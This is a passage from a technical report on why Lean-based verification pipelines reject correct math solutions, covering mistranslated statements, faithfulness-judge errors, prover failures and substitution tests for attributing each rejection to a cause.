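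The closest evidence comes from *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), for which Lean experts formalized 60 olympiad-style problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the formal statement and a correct informal proof, and had to write a Lean proof. This is close to the task of a proof-level pipeline, except that the model could depart from the informal proof. On average, 4.6% of attempts succeeded on the basic problems and 0.8% on the advanced ones. With 128 attempts per problem, the model solved only 6 of the 30 basic problems and 1 of the 30 advanced ones. It solved just as many without seeing the informal proofs.

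The same model did far better inside LEAP, a system that breaks a theorem into smaller lemmas, uses Lean's error messages and reuses what it has already proved. With no informal proofs to work from, LEAP proved 25 of the basic problems and 17 of the advanced ones. A false-negative rate measured with single-pass proof writing, as in FATE, can therefore greatly overstate the rate for a pipeline that lets the same kind of model work iteratively.

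LEAP's results also allow a rough estimate of how often a final-answer pipeline might reject correct solutions. A pipeline that used LEAP as its prover and always had a faithful statement would reject every correct solution to the 18 problems that LEAP could not prove. That would be 30% of correct solutions if they were spread evenly over all 60 problems, but solvers succeed more often on easy problems. Experts gave an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55% on the basic set and 18% on the advanced set, so perhaps three-quarters of correct solutions would be to basic problems, which would lower the rate to about 23%.

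This guess covers only failures of proof search. Mistranslated problems would raise the rate, while a stronger prover or a larger budget would lower it. The guess also treats each problem as one that LEAP either always or never proves, although another run might prove a slightly different set. *ProofFlow* (2025) gives a sense of how much translation could add in a proof-level pipeline. When its system formalized whole proofs, 32% to 47% of the steps failed at translation, depending on the configuration, usually because the Lean version had a different meaning. That study used 2025 models and scored translations rather than expert-graded solutions, so its percentages can't simply be added to the 23%.

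## Assigning each false rejection to a cause

A developer who knows that a pipeline rejects 30% of correct solutions still doesn't know what to fix, because a missing definition, a misspelled name, a lost assumption and a search that stopped too early can all produce a reward of 0. Telling these causes apart requires written definitions, so that different people label the same case the same way. It also requires an experiment, because a log only records where a solution failed.

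### Definitions that two annotators can share

Two Lean experts can use the rules below to label each false rejection independently. They need the problem, the solution, the generated Lean code and the pipeline's log.

| Cause | What the annotator finds | Replacement that should rescue the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Missing library support | Stating the problem faithfully, or proving the statement, takes more than 50 lines of definitions and lemmas that the chosen version of Mathlib lacks | Add the definitions and lemmas |
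| Autoformalizer error | The code does not compile, and an expert can fix it without changing its meaning or adding to the library | Repair the code by hand |
| Statement mistranslation | The code compiles, at once or after repair, but means something different from the source text | Correct the meaning |
| Judge refusal | The statement is faithful, but the faithfulness judge refused it | Overrule the judge |
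| Prover failure or timeout | The statement is faithful, the judge passed it and the library is sufficient, but the search ended without a proof | Give the prover a larger budget, or use a stronger one |

The 50-line limit is arbitrary, but the team needs some limit, because a strong enough prover could build almost any missing lemma from scratch. A few more rules prevent common disagreements:

- If the pipeline tried several translations, label the one that came closest to success. One faithful statement that went unproved tells the team more than ten that didn't compile.
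- For a mistranslation, name the difference and, if possible, give a case that separates the two versions. In the LCM problem, a translation without the GCD assumption allows y = 31. A statement with different wording but the same logical content is faithful, even if it is harder to prove.
- Treat a wrongly extracted answer as a mistranslation, because the theorem is then about the wrong number.
- If a solution has several faults, record all of them. In a proof-level pipeline, label every failed step.
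- Use a separate label, "other", for rejections that follow from the pipeline's own rules, such as a ban on `native_decide`.

In the cases where LeanSide had trouble with undeclared matrices, the student meant matrices but the Lean statement is about numbers. Guo and colleagues could have labeled these cases in either of two ways, which shows why rules like those above are necessary. Under those rules, they are mistranslations. Other correct steps failed because neither Mathlib nor the course's own collection of lemmas contained the theorem they needed, or because a claim that looked trivial on paper had a long formal proof. Annotators would have to apply the 50-line rule to each of these cases to decide whether the library or the prover caused the failure.

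### Why the last logged error is not the cause

Suppose the autoformalizer drops the GCD assumption from the LCM problem. The theorem is now false, so the prover searches until it reaches its limit, and the log ends with a timeout. Raising the limit tenfold would still end in a timeout, because the mistranslation caused the failure.

The team can easily check for this case by having the prover try to disprove the statement. Since experts have accepted the solution, a successful disproof means that the translation is wrong or, occasionally, that the experts are. Here y = 31 is a counterexample, which Lean can confirm with arithmetic alone. The check won't catch a mistranslation that is true but harder to prove than the original.

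An experiment by Leang and colleagues fits this pattern. Magenta returned proofs for 19 of the 30 AIME problems with its faithfulness judge on, but for only 11 when they switched the judge off and sent the first statement that compiled straight to the prover. Bad statements that the judge would have sent back for another try probably reached the prover and failed there. Anyone counting errors by stage would have blamed the prover for these failures.

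In *FORMATHEORIA*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an AI-assisted project that wrote more than 994,000 lines of Lean to formalize parts of the classification of finite simple groups. They warn that a correct translation can also look unprovable when an earlier result is missing, and that mistranslations, missing results and mistakes in the source text can all cause similar problems during proof construction.

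Lean's error messages don't identify which cause is responsible. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) sorts failures into eleven categories, such as syntax errors, type mismatches, timeouts and unknown names. An unknown name may mean that the autoformalizer misspelled something in Mathlib, or that it named a theorem Mathlib doesn't have, which may mean that the library lacks necessary support. One failure can also show several symptoms, so *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, allows several labels per failure and doesn't present their frequencies as separate shares of a total.

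Researchers who study AI agent failures face the same problem. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that issues an improper refund, carrying out a decision made one step earlier. Language models that read such transcripts are poor at finding the responsible step, and on one benchmark the best was right only about 14% of the time. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure. They would require researchers to change the suspected cause, run the system again and compare the result with an unchanged rerun.

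### The substitution test

One way to find which stage of a Lean pipeline caused a false rejection is to replace one stage at a time with a version that is human-made or given more resources, and see which rejections become acceptances. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used this method in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* to study a system that captioned photographs. One component detected objects, another composed candidate captions, and a third ranked them. Online workers corrected the output of one component, and the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected version.

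Before any corrections, people found 57.8% of the captions satisfactory. Correcting only the detector raised this to 68.0%, only the caption writer to 59.3%, and only the ranker to 73.6%. Making all the corrections raised it to 86.9%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker, so they changed their priorities after the test. Online workers made the full set of corrections for 1,000 images for $1,850, but Lean experts would charge far more.

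A team can apply the test to false rejections in four steps:

1. Save every intermediate output, then rerun the unchanged pipeline several times on each rejected solution.
2. Replace one stage's output, keep everything before it fixed, and run the later stages again.
3. Repeat with each of the other stages, and then with combinations of them.
4. Apply the same replacements to samples of accepted solutions and of incorrect ones.

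The unchanged reruns matter because the team selected these solutions for having failed once, and some failures happen by chance. If each of 30 rejected solutions had a 10% chance of passing on a second try, about three would pass even after a useless replacement. Saving the random seed may not remove this noise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical saved states of a simulated task, using the same seeds. At one rate of random tool failures, 9 of 24 continued differently from the original run, and at a higher rate, 20 of 24 did. The saved state had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position made all 24 match. Teams may be unable to control the randomness of online models, so repeated runs are the practical alternative.

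Step 4 guards against replacements that make results worse or only make the pipeline more lenient. When Nushi and colleagues' workers corrected only the activities detected in each photograph, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, from 57.8% to 57.1%, partly because the caption writer handled the corrected words badly. In Lean, correcting a statement can turn an easy theorem into a hard one, so a correct solution that used to pass may fail. A larger budget or an overruled judge may also let more wrong solutions through. The expert who corrects a statement should aim only for the right meaning, not for a form that suits the prover.

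In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) ran something close to a substitution test on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems with Lean statements. They corrected more than 300 of the statements by hand. A pipeline that translated each problem into Lean itself earned credit for 69.7% of the test problems, and the same prover reached 74.2% when it started from the corrected statements. The corrected statements therefore recovered 4.5 of the 30.3 percentage points that the pipeline had lost, or about 15%. On a harder version that keeps the original competition wording and withholds the answers, they raised the success rate from 61.5% to 72.5%, recovering about 29% of the losses. The prover or the library caused most of the other failures.

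These are net changes for whole problems, not counts of expert-graded solutions, and the models date from 2025. Corrections can also reduce the number of problems proved. The same study included 45 test problems that the original benchmark had greatly simplified. The strongest prover proved 42 of the simplified theorems but only 36 of the restored ones.

### An example with 30 rejections

In a hypothetical example, a pipeline rejects 30 of 100 correct solutions, and all 30 fail again in several unchanged reruns. The team then tries one replacement at a time. Correcting the statement recovers 12 solutions, adding definitions and lemmas recovers 8, increasing the proof budget tenfold recovers 4, repairing the code by hand recovers 6, and overruling the judge recovers none.

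The four numbers add up to 30, so the problem looks solved. But the total is a coincidence. Here is what each solution actually needed:

| Solutions | What turns the rejection into an acceptance |
|---:|---|
| 12 | A corrected statement |
| 5 | Added definitions and lemmas |
| 1 | A larger budget |
| 6 | Repaired code |
| 3 | Either added lemmas or a larger budget |
| 3 | Both a corrected statement and a larger budget |

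Three solutions were counted twice in the single replacements, because either an expert or a longer prover search can supply the missing lemma. Another three had a mistranslated statement whose corrected version is too hard to prove within the normal budget, so no single replacement recovered them and they were left out of the count.

The team might instead make the replacements one after another and leave each in place. Every solution then counts once, but the shares depend on the order:

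| Order of replacement | Statement | Library | Budget | Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Statement, library, budget, code | 12 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Statement, budget, library, code | 12 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Library, budget, statement, code | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Budget, library, statement, code | 15 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 13.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 6 |

A false rejection is attributed to the earlier of two replacements if either would correct it alone, and to the later one if both are needed. The number of solutions attributed to the budget can therefore range from 1 to 7 depending on the order of the replacements, even though the pipeline is the same.

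Epidemiologists face this problem when they divide cases of a disease among risk factors. In an example from *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, smoking accounts for 41.2% of cases of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together account for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust gets the remaining 10.0%, but dust might get more if it were counted first. One remedy, which *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* also describes, is to average each factor's share over every possible order. With m factors there are m! orders, and the averages always add up to the total. Shah uses this average, the Shapley value, to divide blame between an agent's steps. In a simulated failure that required two mistakes, the method gave the mistakes almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45.

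An average hides the overlaps that a developer needs to know about. Alongside it, the team should publish the number of solutions that each replacement recovers alone, the combinations needed to recover the rest, and the range over all orders. In this example, a developer with money for only one improvement should compare the single results, where correcting statements recovers the most. A developer who can afford two should also consider the combined results, since better translation and a larger budget together recover 19 solutions, three more than the sum of their single results.

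Testing every combination of four replacements takes 16 runs for each solution, or 480 in all, but the experts have to prepare each correction only once. The sample is still small. If 12 of 30 rejections need only a corrected statement, the Wilson interval for that share is 25% to 58%, and it would be wider if the sample included several solutions to the same problem.

### The Lean-as-judge study

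Bourigault and colleagues recorded how far answers got through a Lean pipeline on a much larger scale, but without expert grades. They started with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and kept the 378 whose answers a program could compare, leaving out proof-only questions and problems that depend on diagrams. A small math model from 2024 solved each problem 32 times. The researchers grouped equivalent answers into classes, so that 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 counted as the same answer, and weighted each class by its share of the 32 solutions.

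A general coding model then wrote four Lean versions for each of the four most common classes, with one round of repair when the code did not compile. The pipeline searched for proofs by running a fixed set of tactics, with a limit of 20 seconds per script. Each class's status was the best that any of its versions reached.

| Best status | Answer classes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unformalized | 741 | 52.8% |
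| Ill-typed (did not compile) | 251 | 17.9% |
| Compiled but unproved | 271 | 19.3% |
| Proved | 140 | 10.0% |
| Timed out | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,403 | 100% |

Bourigault and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck came before proof search. But a class's status doesn't show why it went unproved. The pipeline never attempted classes outside the top four, and the paper does not report how many of the 741 unformalized classes were skipped for this reason. The absence of timeouts doesn't rule out the prover as a cause either, because a simple tactic can fail long before its 20-second limit. The 271 compiled but unproved classes may include wrong answers, mistranslations and true statements that the tactics couldn't prove.

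The researchers also ran the pipeline with two autoformalizers that specialize in Lean, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The solutions and tactics stayed the same, so only the translation stage changed. The smaller autoformalizer raised the share of problems with at least one proved answer from 28% to 79%, but the larger one raised it only to 64%.

The results for the two specialists show how misleading a status can be. With the larger one, compiled but unproved classes rose from 191 to 323, while proved classes fell from 493 to 347. The prover hadn't changed, although the statuses make it look worse. The larger model's statements compiled about as often, but the same tactics proved fewer of them. The statements may have been awkwardly written, or they may have been more faithful and therefore harder to prove. Either explanation is possible, because the researchers checked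 faithfulness only for the coding model's proofs. The number of unformalized classes was almost the same with both specialists, 656 and 651, which suggests that the pipeline never tried most of them.

An automated check of 314 proofs from the coding model found that 73.6% established something true and nontrivial, but when one annotator examined 45 examples by hand, many of the proofs left out the actual problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one theorem states that there is a number n greater than 125 with n = 129. In the hand check, all six arithmetic identities were faithful to the problem, but none of the six statements about divisors or the existence of a number was. Weighting these results by how common each type was gives an estimated faithful share of about 43%. With so few examples of each type, the true share could plausibly be from about 25% to 55%.

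### What the study implies about false rejections

None of these figures is a false-negative rate. The 378 problems had 1,403 classes, with at most one correct class per problem, so at least 1,025 classes were wrong answers that a pipeline should reject. The study also compared final answers with a reference, so no expert graded the reasoning.

The results do allow a lower bound on a related rate. The most common answer was right for about 91% of problems, and Lean proved some answer for 28%. Even if every one of those proofs belonged to a problem with a right majority answer, 91 − 28 = 63% of all problems would have a right majority answer and no proof. Dividing by 91% gives

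(0.91 − 0.28) / 0.91 ≈ 69%.

So the pipeline proved nothing for at least 69% of the problems where the majority answer was right. With the smaller specialist, this lower bound is (0.91 − 0.79) / 0.91, or 13%, and with the larger one it is 30%.

Some of the proofs were for wrong answers, which allows a tighter bound. When at least one answer to a problem was proved in Lean, the most common proved answer was right 86% of the time with both the coding model and the smaller specialist. A right majority answer with a proof would always be the most common proved answer, so at most 0.28 × 0.86 = 24% of problems had one with the coding model and 0.79 × 0.86 = 68% with the specialist. Therefore, at least 74% of right majority answers had no proof with the coding model, and at least 25% had none with the specialist.

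The true shares could be higher, particularly if only faithful proofs counted. The results show that changing the autoformalizer alone can change the outcome a lot. But they come from small models and a few seconds of search, so they don't indicate how often a strong pipeline in late 2026 would fail.

Proofs were missing more often for harder problems, and the rate also varied by subject. On average, proved answers covered 44% of the sampled solutions for the easiest problems and 16% for the hardest. They covered 31% in number theory, 23% in algebra, 19% in geometry and only 5% in calculus and analysis, where a training reward based on this pipeline would rarely have credited a correct answer.

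### Why the log cannot settle it, and when to abstain

Bourigault and colleagues prove in their indistinguishability proposition that a log with one proved answer and an unresolved rival is compatible with either answer being correct. Any rule that uses only the log must make the same choice in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

One of their examples asks for the side length of an equilateral triangle inscribed in a parabola. The correct answer, 16√3, came up in 88% of the solutions, but its Lean version didn't compile. The only answer with a proof was 16, which came up in 3% of the solutions, and that proof showed only that 16 = 16.

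Their system returns the most common proved answer only if three numbers reach their thresholds and Lean has not proved two conflicting answers. Otherwise it abstains. Typed coverage is the share of solutions whose answer has a Lean statement that compiles. Proved coverage is the share whose answer Lean proved. The margin is the share of solutions giving the most common proved answer minus the share giving the most common unproved one. In the triangle problem the margin is 1/32 − 28/32, or about −84%, so the system abstains.

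The margin was the main indicator of whether the leading proved answer was right. That answer was right 98% of the time when the margin was at least 50 points, but in only one of ten problems when the margin was negative.

To set the thresholds, the researchers used problems with known answers and required 95% confidence that no more than 15% of the returned answers would be wrong. In one method, they compared 125 combinations of thresholds on the same 151 problems and corrected for the number of combinations tried. In the other, they chose a combination using 76 separate problems and tested only that one on the 151. The correction makes the 15% limit harder to meet. In one split of the data, a combination returned 35 answers with one error. The upper limit on its error rate was 26% with the correction, but would have been about 13% if the combination had been chosen in advance.

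With the coding model, the stricter method found no acceptable thresholds in any of 20 random splits. The other method found them in 12 splits, where the system answered about 21% of problems with 93% accuracy. With the smaller specialist, the stricter method succeeded in 17 splits and the other in all 20, and the system answered about 48% of problems with 98% accuracy. Taking the most common answer on every problem was right 91% of the time, so abstaining adds a guaranteed limit on errors among the problems the system answers. On a harder set of 164 competition problems, the coding model produced so few proofs that neither method accepted any answers.

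## Mistranslated statements and faithful statements wrongly refused

Abstention thresholds limit how often a pipeline returns a wrong answer, but they don't measure how many correct solutions it loses because a statement was mistranslated or because an overly strict faithfulness judge rejected a faithful translation. Lean experts have now checked enough translations by hand to estimate the two errors separately.

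### How a mistranslation blocks a correct solution

Subtracting b from a and then adding it back gives a. This is true for all integers, but suppose the autoformalizer uses natural numbers:

```lean
theorem sub_then_add (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := by
  sorry
```

Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0 in ℕ. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 3, so the theorem is false. Changing ℕ to ℤ makes it true.

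A dropped assumption can do the same damage. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested how well models translate textbook statements, one of which concerns a nonempty set of real n × n matrices. If the set is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. Their system wrote, in essence:

```lean
theorem identity_mem {n : ℕ} (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
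    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := by
  sorry
```

A human reader assumes that every matrix in the set G has an inverse. Mathlib gives every square matrix an "inverse" and uses the zero matrix for those that don't have one. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all three assumptions, but it lacks the identity (for n ≥ 1). The theorem also needs to assume that every matrix in G is invertible. This omission is easy to miss, and three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, while one of the two judge models gave it 10.

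A wrong number type can also have the opposite effect and make a false claim provable. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, took a correct step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5, changed the result from 45 to 51, and gave it to the autoformalizer Kimina. A simplified version of what can happen is:

```lean
theorem altered_step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51 := by
  sorry
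```

If x is a real number and 3ˣ = 5, the answer is 9 × 5 = 45. But no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so a theorem that assumes one does is true whatever it concludes, and Lean will accept a proof of the wrong answer. When Kimina translated the original step, which had the answer 45, it correctly made x a real number.

Lean has other conventions that can lead an autoformalizer to mistranslate a statement. Dividing by zero gives 0, for example, and so does taking the square root of −1 in the real numbers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, wrote programs that look for such problems in published benchmarks. One program flags a subtraction of natural numbers unless it can prove that the result won't be cut off at zero. The programs raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 statements and produced machine-checked certificates for 398 of the warnings.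 These counts don't give an error rate, because they include several versions of the same benchmarks and 199 of the certified faults are axioms in a single collection.

The team also corrected 20 statements with certified faults and ran two small provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, because the faults made success impossible. After correction, one solved 3 and the other solved 2, so fixing the statements was seldom enough for provers this weak. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov and colleagues repaired 16 unprovable statements, and their strongest prover then solved 9 of them.

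### Autoformalizers that correct the solver's mistakes

Cornish and colleagues measured both kinds of mistranslation. They call it error induction when a valid step becomes a false Lean statement, and silent correction when an invalid step becomes a true one. They took 12,784 steps from human-verified solutions and had a language model alter a copy of each to make it invalid. Eight autoformalizers translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove and to disprove every translation.

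Four of the eight were small models trained specifically to write Lean. They rarely turned valid steps into statements the prover could refute, but they often turned invalid steps into provable ones. The model with the least error induction, Goedel, also had the most silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean. A developer who picks an autoformalizer only for its low rate of false rejections could get one that silently corrects the solver's mistakes.

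The general-purpose models Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had much less silent correction than Goedel while keeping error induction low, so a pipeline doesn't have to accept one error to avoid the other. All error-induction rates are lower bounds, since a false statement counts only if the prover refutes it.

### Judges and experts in 2025

Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts check Lean translations of 244 competition problems that an automated judge had also checked. The judge used one language model to translate each Lean statement back into English and another to compare the result with the original problem.

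| Autoformalizer and attempts | Judge passes | Experts pass |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimina, 1 attempt | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina, 128 attempts | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald, 1 attempt | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald, 128 attempts | 97.5% | 62.7% |

With one attempt, the judge was far too strict on Kimina. Experts accepted 88.1% of the translations as faithful, and the judge refused at least a third of those (29.5 percentage points). This minimum assumes that every translation the judge passed was faithful.

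With 128 translation attempts per problem, the judge looks far too lenient. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that more attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Even a judge that passes only 5% of bad translations would almost certainly pass at least one out of 128 if its mistakes were independent. The comparison with the experts is rough, though, because they looked only at the first translation that compiled, which may not be the one the judge passed.

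Ospanov and colleagues also ran whole pipelines from the English problem to a Lean proof. The published accuracies were about 97% for translation and 70% for proof, which would give about 68% combined if the failures were independent. They put the best combined accuracy at about 36%, although one newer prover in their results reached 49%, and 70% on the corrected benchmark.

Most of this shortfall came from wrongful acceptance. With Kimina's autoformalizer and prover, Lean accepted proofs for 60.2% of the original problems, but the team gave credit for only 35.2%, because the other proofs were for greatly simplified versions of the problems. On the corrected benchmark, Lean's acceptance rate rose only slightly, to 62.3%, while the share the team credited rose to 58.6%.

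### Blinded audits of newer judges

The best estimates of how often a judge rejects faithful statements come from Zhang and colleagues. They took 227 statements from four open university textbooks covering analysis, topology and algebra. A translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. Blinded human reviewers then graded translations from two systems.

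Three reviewers graded 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, and by majority found 47 faithful. The two-judge rule refused 3 of the 47, or 6% (95% Wilson interval 2% to 17%), and passed 2 of the 12 unfaithful ones. Six of the 13 refused translations hadn't compiled. The judges refused the other seven, three of them wrongly.

The other system was the team's own translation agent, a version of GPT-5.2 that could search the library and read Lean's error messages. The judges refused 67 of its compiling translations, and the reviewers found 13 of these (19%) faithful. An expert graded 70 of the 131 translations that passed and accepted 67, which suggests that about 125 of the 131 were faithful. The judges therefore refused about 13 of 138 faithful translations, a false-refusal rate of 9%. Lean later showed that at least two of the 13 were unfaithful, which lowers the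 estimate to about 8%.

In one mistaken refusal, Gemini gave 5 out of 10 to a system's translation that every reviewer who scored it accepted. The translation used Mathlib's own definitions to state that every contractible space (one that can shrink continuously to a point) is connected and has trivial homotopy groups.

These rates cover only the judge, since a pipeline that retries after a refusal may still accept the solution.

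### Why better translators leave the judge to blame

Zhang and colleagues then tested two newer translators, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. GPT-5.2 passed 189 translations from each model and refused 25 compiled translations from GPT-6 Astra and 29 from Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5, rather than human reviewers, examined each refusal with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its findings. This review attributed only 4 of the 54 refusals to translation errors. It attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and the remaining 7 to one or both of these causes.

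About 81% of refusals were justified for the older agent, compared with 7% for the newer models. The share fell because the newer models made far fewer translation errors for the judge to catch, not because the judge got worse. If all 378 translations that it passed from the newer models were faithful, then 32 to 50 mistaken refusals imply a false-refusal rate of 8% to 12%, close to the 9% for the agent.

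Suppose a judge refuses 10% of faithful translations and passes 10% of unfaithful ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 translations from a weak and a strong translator.

| | Weak translator | Strong translator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfaithful translations | 300 | 10 |
| Unfaithful and refused | 270 | 9 |
| Faithful but refused | 70 | 99 |
| Share of refusals that are justified | 79% | 8% |

In general, if e is the share of translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge refuses, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it passes, then

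justified share = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If f and m are both 10%, most refusals are mistaken once fewer than 10% of translations are unfaithful. Below that rate, a better translator can do little to reduce false refusals, so the developer has to improve the judge.

The figure of 4 in 54 depends on models reviewing models' work, and Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own. When Zhang and colleagues tested the review on refusals that humans had graded, it found 47 of 57 real errors. If it is equally good at finding the newer models' errors, correcting for the ones it misses would raise the 4 only to about 5. Some of the evidence against the judge doesn't depend on the review. GPT-5.2 gave different grades to the two translations in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent, and it once gave 10 and 2 to translations that were essentially identical.

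### Small changes in wording

Rewording a problem can also determine whether the translation works. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, wrote 60 rules for rewording a problem without changing its meaning, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". They applied the rules to undergraduate problems (ProofNet#) and competition problems (miniF2F), and tested seven models.

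In one example, the model o1 correctly translated "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple", using Mathlib's name `IsSimpleGroup`. After the team reworded the sentence as "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple", o1 wrote `SimpleGroup`, which doesn't exist, and the code failed to compile.

Feng and colleagues report that the original and reworded versions led to equivalent Lean statements in only 19% to 56% of cases, depending on the model and the problems. These figures are hard to interpret, and the breakdown of errors is more informative. A pair counts as inconsistent if either version fails to compile, so the consistency rates should be no higher than the share of pairs in which both versions compiled, but Feng and colleagues report that share as only 7% to 21%.

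| Problems | Model | Failures | Unknown name | Syntax | Elaboration | Other |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProofNet# | GPT-5.4 | 151 | 34.4% | 11.9% | 23.2% | 30.5% |
| ProofNet# | o3 | 159 | 50.3% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 20.8% |
| ProofNet# | o1 | 198 | 44.9% | 19.2% | 10.1% | 25.8% |
| ProofNet# | o4-mini | 262 | 46.2% | 13.4% | 12.6% | 27.9% |
| miniF2F | GPT-5.4 | 368 | 10.1% | 48.4% | 28.5% | 13.0% |
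| miniF2F | o3 | 265 | 21.1% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 17.7% |
| miniF2F | o1 | 401 | 20.2% | 34.2% | 24.7% | 20.9% |
| miniF2F | o4-mini | 416 | 18.5% | 31.0% | 28.4% | 22.1% |

An elaboration error occurs when Lean can parse the code but can't work out its types or other missing details. Undergraduate problems rely on Mathlib's many named concepts, and models often invented names. Competition problems need fewer of these concepts, and more of their failures came from malformed code. When the code for both wordings compiled, the two versions were usually almost identical, so rewording mostly affected whether the code compiled rather than what it meant. A solution rejected because of an elaboration error might pass if the pipeline reworded the problem and tried again.

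### Mechanical checks against a reference

Lean can check a translation against a trusted formal version of the problem, if one exists. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEq+, a check that tries to prove each version from the other. The paper also released ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 human-labeled translations for testing such checks.

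Proving each statement from the other is, on its own, too lenient a test of whether they match. Mathlib contains proofs that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational, so a prover can "derive" either fact from the other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) allows only steps that rephrase, specialize or weaken a statement, and a program checks the finished proof for any other kind of step.

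On 1,303 pairs of translated and reference statements from ProofNetVerif, SemantEq accepted no unfaithful translations but rejected 34% of those equivalent to the reference. BEq+ accepted 10 unfaithful translations and rejected 38% of the equivalent ones. These rates use labels revised by Li and colleagues. With the original human labels, the rejection rates are 49% for SemantEq and 51% for BEq+. Li and colleagues changed 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent, and they reviewed 88 of these because their own programs had rejected the pair. This selective review favors SemantEq, so its true rejection rate may be higher than 34%.

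Many refusals occur because the search can't find a proof, so Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs and used a program to audit them. With their best prompt, this method refused 77 of 407 equivalent pairs, or 19%. Accepting any proofs that compiled would have cut the refusals to 20, or 5%. But under two other prompts, the model produced compiling proofs in both directions for 43 and 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. The audit passed none of the 104, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team had relabeled most of those pairs as non-equivalent after the audit refused them.

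A benchmark's reference statement can also be wrong. One exercise asks for a proof that, for n > 1, the integers modulo n do not form a group under multiplication. In the study by Feng and colleagues, o3 first wrote that no group structure exists on this set and then, after a rewording, that some element has no multiplicative inverse. They counted the first version as correct because it matched the reference, and the second as a failure. But the first version is false, since the set is a group under addition, while the second is true and captures what the exercise means. A pipeline that relied on this reference would therefore accept a statement that cannot be proved and reject a faithful one.

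### Checks that need no reference

Most new problems have no formal reference. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combines language-model review with two mechanical checks that don't need one. A numerical check evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. A vacuity check looks for statements that are true for trivial reasons. For example, it replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder. If the proof still compiles, the assumptions usually contradict each other.

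The vacuity check caught an error that every language-model judge in the study had missed. A reference work lists the zeros of a special function in order of increasing absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by increasing real part. No such list exists, because the zeros include ones with real parts arbitrarily close to 0. The theorem's assumptions were therefore contradictory, which made it vacuously true.

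Mei and Douglas tested their method on three labeled collections. FLMF consists of formulas for special functions, and the other two contain university mathematics. The error rates below come from the counts Mei and Douglas published. "Refused" is the share of correct statements that a method flags, and "passed" is the share of incorrect statements that it doesn't flag.

| Method | FLMF: refused | FLMF: passed | Beyond Compilation: refused | Beyond Compilation: passed | ProofNet: refused | ProofNet: passed |
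|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 alone | 12% | 25% | 3% | 23% | 1% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 18% | 10% | 11% | 9% | 8% | 13% |
| Combined checks | 45% | 2% | 38% | 3% | 15% | 7% |

In all three collections, the stricter methods let fewer errors through but refused more statements labeled correct. Some of those refusals were justified. Experts reviewed the statements from Beyond Compilation that the combined checks had flagged despite a "correct" label and found only 35 false alarms, about 14% of the 245 statements labeled correct. Many of the other flagged statements faithfully translated textbook claims that were themselves false. On ProofNet, however, nearly all the flags on statements labeled correct were false alarms.

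The numerical check caused almost none of the false alarms. It raised none on the two university collections and four on a set of research-level statements, all because of errors in connecting the check to those projects' definitions. The language-model review caused most of the false alarms, and the vacuity check caused some by flagging statements that were just easy to prove. A proof-level pipeline should use the vacuity check carefully, since many steps in a good proof are easy.

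### Does a looser judge reduce false rejections?

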